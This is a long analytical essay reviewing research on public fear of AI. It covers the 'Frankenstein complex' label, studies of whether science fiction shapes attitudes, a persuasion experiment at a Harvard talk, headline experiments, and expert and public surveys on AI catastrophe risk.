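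McNamara and Thornton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)*, propose a name for the distress of people whose jobs AI threatens. They say such fears can be legitimate responses to real changes, and tell clinicians to ask about them without immediately pathologizing the patient. The word "dysfunction" fits poorly with that advice. Their proposed screening questionnaire has five statements, each scored from 0 to 4, and they suggest a closer look at anyone who scores 10 or more. A translator who is sure that AI will replace her profession and make her skills obsolete scores 8 on the two statements about those beliefs. If she also has some trouble imagining a meaningful future in her career, she reaches 10, even if she reports no distress and does not avoid news about AI. McNamara and Thornton say that researchers still need to validate the questionnaire and set a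 proper cut-off.

The Australian doctor Grant Blashki describes a patient who told him they had anxiety about AI. In *‘I think I have AI anxiety’* (2026), he writes that this was a persistent unease and not clinical anxiety, and that AI anxiety "is not irrational" at this moment in history. He mainly has in mind jobs, surveillance, faked videos and the power of a few companies, and says that fears of an AI apocalypse are not an everyday concern for most people. His reassurance therefore applies less to people who do fear an apocalypse. He is also making a judgement about the world, and medical training gives a doctor no special authority to say whether a fear of AI is reasonable or excessive.

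### The comparison with climate anxiety

Therapists had a similar argument about climate change. Many warned their colleagues against treating climate anxiety as an illness, because the danger is real and a distressed patient may have understood it accurately. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 59% said they were very or extremely worried about climate change. More than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives.

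A clinician who calls climate anxiety proportionate can point to measured warming and broad scientific agreement about its cause. There is not yet comparable evidence or agreement for the claim that people will lose control of AI, so people who dislike the phrase "Frankenstein complex" can't show that their own fear is healthy just by comparing it to climate anxiety.

Psychologists could measure AI anxiety the way they measure climate anxiety. The climate anxiety scale that Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia published in 2020 measures whether thinking about climate change makes it hard to sleep, concentrate, work or enjoy time with friends. Someone who expects a catastrophe but has none of these difficulties gets a low score. A similar scale for AI would identify the people who need help, and it would give a low score to a researcher who expects an AI catastrophe but remains calm.

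### Helping people who are impaired

Some people who fear AI are in serious trouble and need help, such as a student who lies awake every night thinking about superintelligence, stops going to lectures because he sees no future to prepare for, and loses his friends. Some defenders of the "Frankenstein complex" label may have people like him in mind, and they are right that telling him his arguments are good won't make him well.

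A therapist treating someone for fear of AI doesn't have to decide whether the patient is right about AI. Doctors treat cancer patients for dread and insomnia without suggesting that the cancer is imaginary. Under the DSM, a clinician can diagnose adjustment disorder when someone's reaction to a stressful event or situation significantly impairs his life, without finding that his distress is out of proportion. McNamara and Thornton recommend ordinary treatments for insomnia and anxiety, such as relaxation training and structured routines, which treat the symptoms without trying to change the patient's forecast.

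Blashki finds that anxiety about health, the environment or technology usually eases once people make the worry specific and find something to do about it. He advises them to cut down on sensational news, learn how AI is used in their own field, and ask who is responsible when it goes wrong. If the student follows this advice, he may start sleeping again. He may then decide that he had exaggerated the danger, or he may still think that AI could escape human control and go to work on preventing it.

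## Studies of whether fiction shapes public fear of AI

People who speak of a Frankenstein complex usually imply that the public learned to fear AI from novels and films. Atkinson said so for ITIF in 2015, and many experts hold similar views. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2024), experts complained that Hollywood and science fiction distract the public from what the technology can do now. They may be right, but they were describing what other people think, and researchers can ask those people directly.

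The media researcher Jenny Kitzinger interviewed scientists and policymakers and concluded in 2010 that many of them used a "sci-fi alibi", blaming fiction for people's worries about a technology, which let them dismiss those worries without debating them. Pintér (2026) describes her findings in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a research review published in the Hungarian journal *Médiakutató*.

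The claim that fear of AI comes from fiction can mean that fiction supplies the images people use when they think about AI, that it makes them more afraid, or that it is the only reason they are afraid. A woman might picture the Terminator whenever she hears about AI and feel no fear. A man might be a little more afraid because of the film, and much more afraid because a chatbot now does half his job. Films could fully explain public fear only if fiction were the sole reason for it, and even then the fear might be correct.

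### Cultivation theory

Much of this research draws on cultivation theory, which the communication researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed in the 1970s. They argued that people who watch a lot of television slowly come to believe the world resembles what they see. For example, murder is far more common on television than in ordinary life, so heavy viewers should overestimate the danger of violence. Later researchers applied the idea to single genres, including science fiction.

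The theory's prediction about AI depends on what the films show. Viewers have seen HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, but also Data, the likeable android in *Star Trek*. According to *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), earlier writers thought that menacing machines outnumber friendly ones but had not counted them systematically. If the friendly ones have enough influence, heavy viewers could be no more afraid of AI than anybody else.

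Researchers usually test whether fiction shapes fear of AI by asking people how much science fiction they watch and how they feel about AI, then checking whether the answers are correlated. If heavy viewers are more afraid, the films may have frightened them, or frightened people may seek out films about what they fear. An anxious temperament may also lead some people both to worry about machines and to enjoy grim stories.

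A correlation of zero is also hard to interpret. People who love technology tend to watch science fiction and may start out with a high opinion of AI. If the films frighten them a little, they could end up as worried as people who never watch any, and a survey would show no connection.

### Where people get their pictures of AI

There is good evidence that fiction supplies images of AI. In March 2020, Brewer and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI, and 11% mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator*. Karim Nader and colleagues combined focus groups with an online survey of Americans. Pintér reports that 11% of their participants named a fictional machine, such as HAL or R2-D2, when asked to describe AI in one word. Most of Nader's participants thought that films and games portray AI both positively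 and negatively. About 57% picked *Black Mirror*, a gloomy television series, as the most realistic portrayal.

In an Italian study that Pintér also describes, 422 young people wrote down what the word "robot" made them think of. "Film" was the eighth most common answer, given by about 15%, and 6% wrote "Isaac Asimov".

These shares are not large. Almost half of the Americans in the 2020 survey gave a general answer about technology, such as "robots" or "computer". But a survey that asks for a first thought gets only a few words from each person, and fiction comes up much more often when people talk at length. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews with 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering. Fifty of them brought up science fiction unprompted.

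Vicsek and Pinter asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, whether or not they thought either was likely. The students easily came up with bad futures, such as wars against robots and machine dictatorships, and about a third of the sample just named a film and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. Their good futures were short and rather dull, with better healthcare and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter found only a few references to hopeful science fiction in all the interviews. They call this difference between the bad and good futures an "imagination gap".

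However, when asked what they expected to happen, few students predicted the plot of a film. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought the films greatly exaggerated something partly true, and tended to put any such disaster 100 to 200 years away. One student said she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection didn't think the future would be like that.

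Someone who mentions the Terminator may be using it as shorthand. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears?*, found the same habit in 20 British focus groups, in which 133 people discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology. Participants named more than 40 books and films. Frankenstein came up in about half of the groups, sometimes as a warning and sometimes as a joke. One woman said the phrase "Franken foods" always made her laugh because she imagined monster carrots chasing people down the street. A researcher who only counted references to Frankenstein would have treated her comment as evidence of a Frankenstein complex.

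### Are science fiction viewers more afraid?

In 2015, Liang and Lee surveyed 1,541 Americans using the four questions about fear of robots and AI discussed earlier. They also asked how often people watched science fiction, on a seven-point scale. People who watched more were more afraid, even after Liang and Lee controlled for demographic differences. Pintér describes the relationship as moderate. This is the best survey evidence for defenders of the label, but it can't show whether the viewing or the fear came first because respondents were surveyed only once.

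The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013 about autonomous weapons, which critics call "killer robots". By Pintér's account, people who watched more science fiction were considerably more likely to oppose these weapons. Viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were also more likely to oppose them than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. This difference would be expected if the content affected viewers' opinions, but people choose what they watch, and someone who distrusts the army may prefer *The Terminator* for that reason. A person might also oppose these weapons without fearing that they will turn on their makers, for example because nobody would be responsible when one killed a civilian.

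Brewer and colleagues found no such connection. They measured how much people supported developing AI and publicly funding research on it, and how much they opposed banning it, then averaged the answers on a scale from 0 to 4. In March 2020, people who watched a lot of science fiction were no less supportive than people who watched little.

They questioned 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. This helps show the direction of any effect, because a change of opinion between March and September cannot have caused the viewing that people reported in March. Science fiction viewing did not predict any significant change in support. Each step up the four-step viewing scale went with a rise of 0.02 points, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.03. A fall in support of more than about a tenth of a point from the bottom of the scale to the top is therefore unlikely.

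This result is fairly precise, but it covers only six months. A man who saw *The Terminator* in 1984 and has been uneasy about machines ever since would not have become more uneasy between March and September 2020. If films influence people mainly when they are young, a study like this one would miss the effect.

The results also conflict less than they seem to, because Liang and Lee asked about fear while Brewer and colleagues asked about support. Someone who fears AI can still want the government to fund research on it, perhaps to make it safer.

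Brewer and colleagues found that the effect of watching science fiction seemed to depend on whether people also followed technology news and talked about technology. Among people who regularly followed technology news, their model predicted support of 2.89 among keen science fiction viewers and 2.30 among those who never watched any. Among keen viewers, it predicted 2.65 for those who never talked about technology with friends or family and 1.77 for those who often did. They suggest that news coverage, which was more often hopeful than alarming, made the friendly machines in films seem more plausible, while frightening films gave people more to talk about.

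Those explanations are guesses, and the predictions describe people at the extremes of both scales. Adding these combinations to the model explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in people's later support. These combinations are still a reason to doubt any simple rule about how films affect people. Pintér similarly concludes in a review that science fiction's influence on lay people is complex and depends strongly on context.

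People who watch more science fiction can also be more supportive of technologies that fiction has portrayed as horrible. *Black Mirror* has shown copies of human minds trapped inside computers as servants and tortured. Yet in a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched more science fiction were more likely to support developing the technology to upload a mind. Each step up a four-step viewing scale was associated with about 0.3 points more support on a five-point scale. Even frightening stories may get people interested in a technology, or people who like strange technologies may watch more science fiction.

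### Experiments with pictures and films

An experiment can avoid the problem that people choose what they watch. If researchers randomly choose who sees a film, viewers and non-viewers will be similar on average, so a large enough difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the film.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran an experiment of this kind on the same 1,936 people as part of the March 2020 survey. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group instead read that it brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither. Communication researchers call the alarming message a "Pandora's box" frame, or sometimes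 a "Frankenstein's monster" frame.

People who took the survey also saw one of three sets of pictures, or no picture. One set was about the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, and another showed two real household robots. The third showed a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the murderous AI from a Marvel film.

Average support for AI, on the same scale from 0 to 4, came out as follows:

| Text | Average support |
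|---|---|
| Hopeful sentence | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither sentence | 2.50 |
| Alarming sentence | 2.41 |

People who read the hopeful sentence were slightly more supportive than people who read the alarming one. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who read the hopeful sentence would be more supportive about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Neither group differed significantly from people who read neither sentence.

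The pictures alone made no significant difference. With groups of this size, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of less than about a tenth of a point, but it should have detected a large one. The pictures did seem to matter in combination with the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains and read the alarming sentence, and highest (2.70) among those who saw Alexa and Siri and read the hopeful one.

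We can't credit the whole half-point gap to Skynet, though it is large next to the other results, because the two groups differed in both text and picture. They were also the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of about 120 people each, and chance alone would typically put about 0.3 points between the extremes. The extremes did fall where one would expect, which is some evidence that a frightening picture can strengthen a frightening message. Pintér concludes from this experiment that science fiction films may fundamentally influence whether the public accepts AI. That is too strong, since no participant watched a film and the pictures had no clear effect without the text.

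A still of the Terminator is a weak test of whether fiction shapes fear of AI. Most adults have seen the character before, and a glance at it during a survey may have very little effect on someone who has known it for thirty years.

In an experiment within their survey, Young and Carpenter also varied how they described autonomous weapons and whether people thought about science fiction before giving their opinion. Pintér reports that neither change had a significant effect by itself. But among people who already watched a lot of science fiction, the link between watching it and opposing the weapons was stronger if they had been thinking about it beforehand. A film may therefore matter more when something brings it to mind, such as a newspaper article about military robots with a picture of the Terminator at the top.

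In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch the whole of either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students answered questions about robots that care for the elderly after the film and again about two weeks later.

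Students who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what a robot like the one in the film could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and almost all of that difference remained two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points, with a standard error of 0.25, so the sample was too small to rule out either a sizeable increase or a sizeable decrease.

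Appel and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect on willingness, which they calculated by multiplying three links in a chain. The film raised clarity by 1.00 points. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more agreement that such robots fitted the student's own principles and outlook, and each point of that went with 0.79 points more willingness:

*1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30*

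Students were assigned a film at random, so the first of those numbers can be read as an effect of the film. The other two are ordinary correlations, and students who already liked robots may have scored higher on everything. It is also unsurprising that people who say robot care fits their principles say they would use it. If the film did make people 0.30 points more willing by this route, another effect must have made them less willing, because the overall difference was smaller. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a robot may put some people off.

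Their clearest result is that a single film can shape what people imagine, and that the effect lasts at least two weeks. This fits earlier experiments they describe, in which people read stories containing true and false claims and then used both in a general-knowledge quiz. Readers relied less on claims from a fantasy story than on claims from a more ordinary one, so they seem to discount information from strange settings without ignoring it completely.

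However, the robot in *Robot and Frank* is friendly, and Appel and colleagues say that a story in which technology is the dangerous result of human hubris might have had a more negative effect.

Another study that Pintér describes shows why a control group matters. A. P. Kumar and S. Rukmini questioned 128 engineering students who had watched films and read an article about people interacting with robots. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. But as Pintér points out, we can't tell from the study what the students thought beforehand, so perhaps nearly half would have said so anyway.

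None of these experiments randomly assigned people to watch either a whole film in which a machine turns on its makers or a film about something else. Pintér finds few experiments in this field, and few studies that follow people for years. A good experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could show *The Terminator* to one group, *Robot and Frank* to a second and a film without robots to a third. A month later, they could ask separately how dangerous participants think AI is and how frightened they feel. The hard part may be finding participants who don't already know the plot of *The Terminator*.

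### People who have never seen the films

Fifty of the 60 students in Budapest used science fiction to talk about AI, but only 15 said they liked the genre. They had picked up the stories from jokes, internet posts and friends. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

This gives defenders of the label a reasonable answer to the weak survey results. If nearly everybody knows the story, even people who don't watch science fiction have been exposed to it, so comparing them with people who do will understate fiction's influence. A study of a polluted water supply would have the same problem if it compared people who drink a lot of the water with people who drink a little.

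But the answer also makes the defenders' claim harder to test, because it leaves researchers without a comparison group, so they would have to compare whole countries or periods instead. Pintér mentions one such study, which found that in covering AlphaGo's 2016 victory at Go, Chinese newspapers treated the program as a threat less often than American ones did. The researchers thought this was partly because China has no tradition of stories about an AI apocalypse. They may be right, but China and the United States differ in many other ways, including how free journalists are to criticise a technology that the government wants.

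People's own reports are not much help either, because people can't know what they would have thought about AI if nobody had ever made a film about it. Fifty-two of the 60 students said that science fiction had influenced them, and seven of the eight who said it hadn't still mentioned science fiction unprompted. Participants in the British focus groups mostly thought that they were immune to its influence but that other people, especially children, were not.

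Familiar stories may also make people less afraid. A few of the students in Budapest found the films so relentlessly negative that they came to think better of AI. Others associated the danger with killer robots and the distant future, so they felt no urgency about it. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns sound like film plots. If that happens often, fiction could lower some people's estimates of the danger and raise others', and an average across the public would hide both effects.

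### Other sources of fear

The evidence is much clearer that fiction is not the only reason people fear AI. In the 2020 survey, 260 of the 1,936 respondents mentioned some danger when asked what AI brought to mind. Fifty-six wrote about AI taking over or ending the world, 39 about surveillance, and 38 about lost jobs, which people can worry about without having seen a film. Only about 1% of all respondents mentioned both a danger and a work of science fiction.

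People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to mention a danger, but those who followed technology news were. The news followers were also more likely to mention benefits, perhaps because they had more to say. Respondents who mentioned a danger were about a quarter of a point less supportive of AI, while those who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive.

A defender can reply that journalists also borrow from films. Hughes and Kitzinger's team analysed six months of British press coverage and found references to fiction in 26% of articles about nanotechnology, 13% of those about human genetics and 9% of those about GM crops. Some people who think they learned about a danger from the news may have learned about it indirectly from a film.

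But the focus groups found nanotechnology the least frightening of the three technologies. If references to fiction caused the fear, it should have been the most frightening. People often knew about it only from *Star Trek* or similar programmes, and many associated it with medical treatments. GM crops worried people most, although participants could hardly think of any fiction about them. When the researchers pressed them, three groups suggested *Jack and the Beanstalk*. One man said the frightening thing was not killer plants but large companies that sell farmers both the seeds and the only chemicals that work on them.

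Three technologies are too few to prove a rule, and they differ in many other ways, such as whether people eat them. The reasons people gave are more informative. When they argued that a frightening story might come true, they usually cited real events, such as the thalidomide scandal, mad cow disease or the atomic bomb. Only one of the 20 groups seriously confused fiction with fact. Its members had learned about human cloning almost entirely from films and thought that a clone would blink at the same moment as the original. After the researcher explained the science, they concluded that the films had misled them and asked scientists to educate people like them. Defenders of the label often describe the public as if everyone were like this group.

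Direct experience changes people's fears as well. Vicsek and Pinter did half of their interviews in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other half in 2024 and 2025. The later students relied less on science fiction and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some worried that AI was already taking over creative work that earlier students had thought safe. But a few thought AI's rapid progress made science fiction films look more realistic. The two groups were made up of different people, so the change may partly reflect who took part, but it suggests that surveys from 2013 to 2020 may overstate how much people now rely on fiction.

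Defenders can still grant that people worry about jobs and surveillance for ordinary reasons, and claim more narrowly that fiction explains the fear that AI will escape human control. This is more plausible, because no one has lived through a machine takeover, and the students in Budapest did describe one in scenes from films. But people also hear about that danger from researchers and company executives, who have warned of it in public. To find out how much films contribute, a study would have to separate people who know only *The Terminator* from people who have also heard the arguments.

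## Studies of whether concern follows arguments, information and expertise

Someone who speaks of a Frankenstein complex could mean a fear that persists despite information or one that comes from ignorance. Many people who are afraid of flying stay afraid even though they know the accident statistics. If worry about AI is like that, arguments should hardly change it. Someone who is nervous about chatbots because he has never used one might get over it by trying one. If worry about AI comes from ignorance in this way, it should fade as people learn more, and experts should have little of it.

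### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him about his arguments and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed.

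Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and the study compared the answers of the 89 who responded both before and after. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the ranges' midpoints. This exaggerates the change, because the ranges are wide and the median moved up a whole range at once. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards and six gave a lower one.

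People who knew little about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about it before. Before the talk, familiarity made no significant difference to people's estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with the others. The pattern makes sense if the arguments themselves had an effect, since people who already knew them had presumably taken them into account. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to show a trend. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been more persuaded by one of Kestin's counterarguments, that language models could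 be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

The audience was far from typical, since people who go to a talk about that book are usually interested already. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to. Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity only afterwards, when an impressive talk could have made them feel they had known little. Soares was the only speaker and a co-author of the study. He leads an organisation that wants people to take this danger seriously, so he has a stake in finding that talks like his persuade them.

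Even a perfect sample would show only that people respond to arguments, not that their new estimates are more accurate. Cegłowski found when he listened to the radio in Vermont that a good speaker can also persuade an audience of a false theory. The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise in estimates, but this compares a real shift in the audience's views with a chance one, so it isn't evidence about AI itself. To test accuracy, researchers could give people both sound and flawed arguments and see whether only the sound ones changed their estimates.

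The study is also a weak test of whether the fear is a complex. People with a phobia resist reassurance, but someone terrified of illness will readily believe in one more disease. Soares mostly gave his audience reasons to worry more. A harder test would measure whether worried people calm down after an equally good talk by a sceptic.

Experts' minds can be hard to change as well. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Each read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past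 this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, many of these experts were unworried to begin with, so if failing to change your mind after reading an argument were a sign of a complex, some of the people who dismiss the danger would have one too.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Some researchers who study AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, complain that talk of extinction distracts the public from these harms. If fear of AI worked like a panic, it might well crowd out other concerns. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk has this effect in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

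A control group saw no headlines. The other participants each saw five with short introductions, which presented AI as a threat to humanity, as a source of present harms, or as beneficial. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone between newspapers wouldn't affect the results.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If those headlines had also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. They changed as follows:

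| What people rated about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
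| How large their impact would be | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How large their impact would be | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, and researchers usually require one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they ran many tests. Six of the seven changes were increases, though only the first was clearly more than chance. The one decrease just missed the threshold, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The paper's title is a little stronger than its evidence supports, but the evidence does count against distraction.

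In the third experiment, participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophic ones, and rated the present harms as more likely, whichever headlines they had seen. Reading about the end of humanity shifted their ratings by about a quarter of a point, which seems too small a change to call hysteria.

The experiments tested people's immediate reactions to five headlines, and months of frightening news might have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results leave open what happens to funding and to regulators' attention. A ministry with one small AI team may have to choose between working on extinction risk and biased hiring software, even though a voter can worry about both.

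### What AI researchers think

Many researchers who build AI think it could be catastrophic, which suggests that fear of AI doesn't come only from films. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question, which the Harvard survey later borrowed, was about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a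 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Those figures are now three years old. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024, and in October 2025 its *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon". Kauk still used the 2023 survey as his benchmark in November 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of a panel of AI experts that the institute questions regularly. The experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Assuming AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median expert put this chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming AI soon matches or surpasses the best humans at nearly everything, the median estimates were 5% and 10%. The panel and the question differ from those of 2023, so the two surveys can't show whether experts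 have become more worried.

In another 2026 study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within about five years. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines "catastrophic" in a way that includes a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of privacy, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anybody. The panel also included many people who work on AI risk for a living.

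Researchers who take extinction seriously may still worry more about other things. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named an existential risk when asked for their single biggest worry about AI. This doesn't support the suggestion in Karanam's title that researchers aren't concerned, because a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and a flood of misinformation is nearly certain could reasonably name misinformation.

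These surveys count against the claim that fear of AI depends on fiction. People who train neural networks don't rely on *The Terminator* for information about them, and many of them think that AI could end very badly. Some also reject the films' scenario. When Field asked experts for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". But researchers have seen those films too, and defenders of the label can still say that fiction is enough to frighten people who know nothing else about AI.

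### Why AI expertise is not forecasting expertise

AI researchers know a great deal about how current systems work, but the chance of human extinction from AI also depends on what companies will build, whether governments will intervene, and whether people will notice trouble in time. Similarly, someone who designs car engines may have no better idea than anyone else how many people will die on the roads in 2050, because that also depends on speed limits, drunk drivers and hospitals. Nor can anyone get better at forecasting human extinction through practice, because nobody can check a series of such predictions and learn from the mistakes.

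In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that people who answer such surveys analyze the risk carefully. The spread of the answers supports him. If one researcher says 0% and another says 70%, their shared training does not settle the question, and at least one is badly wrong.

Who becomes an AI researcher probably affects the numbers as well. People who think AI will be a disaster may avoid the field, while others join it to prevent one. The median of 5% is therefore a poor measure of the danger. It is better evidence that people can know the technology well and still worry about it.

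### Whether knowledge reduces concern

In Field's survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned, which appears to contradict the idea that concern comes from ignorance. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Most of the experts (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name.

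Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That may be true, but the survey can't show it, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and the terms Field asked about come largely from researchers who think the danger is real. A survey about astrology would probably find that the people who know the most astrological terms are also the most likely to believe in it. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so whether knowledge goes with concern depends on which knowledge a researcher measures.

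The correlations are modest too. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

Using AI heavily seems to make people in the general public a little less negative about it, although people who like AI presumably also use it more. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 34% of heavy users in the United States had a negative view of AI, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of people who didn't use it. Only 23% of heavy users had a positive view. Adults under 30 were the most negative age group, at 53%.

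Polls conflict on whether younger Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. CBS News found in May 2026 that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and suggested that this might be because younger people know AI better.

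*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI. Yet people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of what AI would do in future, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Wealth, politics and the kinds of jobs people have could explain this, so it doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid. It does make it hard to argue that people fear AI simply because they haven't used it.

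### Experts and the public compared

Experts are usually more positive about AI than the public. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to each rate 15 of 71 possible developments, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". On the whole, experts thought the developments more likely than the public did, but saw less risk and more benefit in them.

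When experts judged how good or bad a development would be overall, they also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did. A defender of the label might take the gap between the two groups as proof that the public is too frightened, but this difference in weighting need not be a mistake on either side. An engineer who builds a loan-approval system and a woman whose application it rejects may agree about how often it makes errors and still disagree about whether the errors are acceptable.

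An earlier comparison, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), surveyed 120 experts and 400 American voters about 18 large-scale AI risks. The voters thought these risks more likely and more damaging than the experts did, according to the summary in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), though both groups favoured regulation.

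The order reverses on at least one question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median member of the public said 35%, the median expert 62%, and the median superforecaster 70%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the public were frightened and experts were calm. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Perhaps the public knew less about how easily such events can happen, or overlooked how low the threshold was.

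### What the public worries about

According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who are more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when chatbots came into wide use and prominent researchers began to warn about AI in public, and people may have been responding to either.

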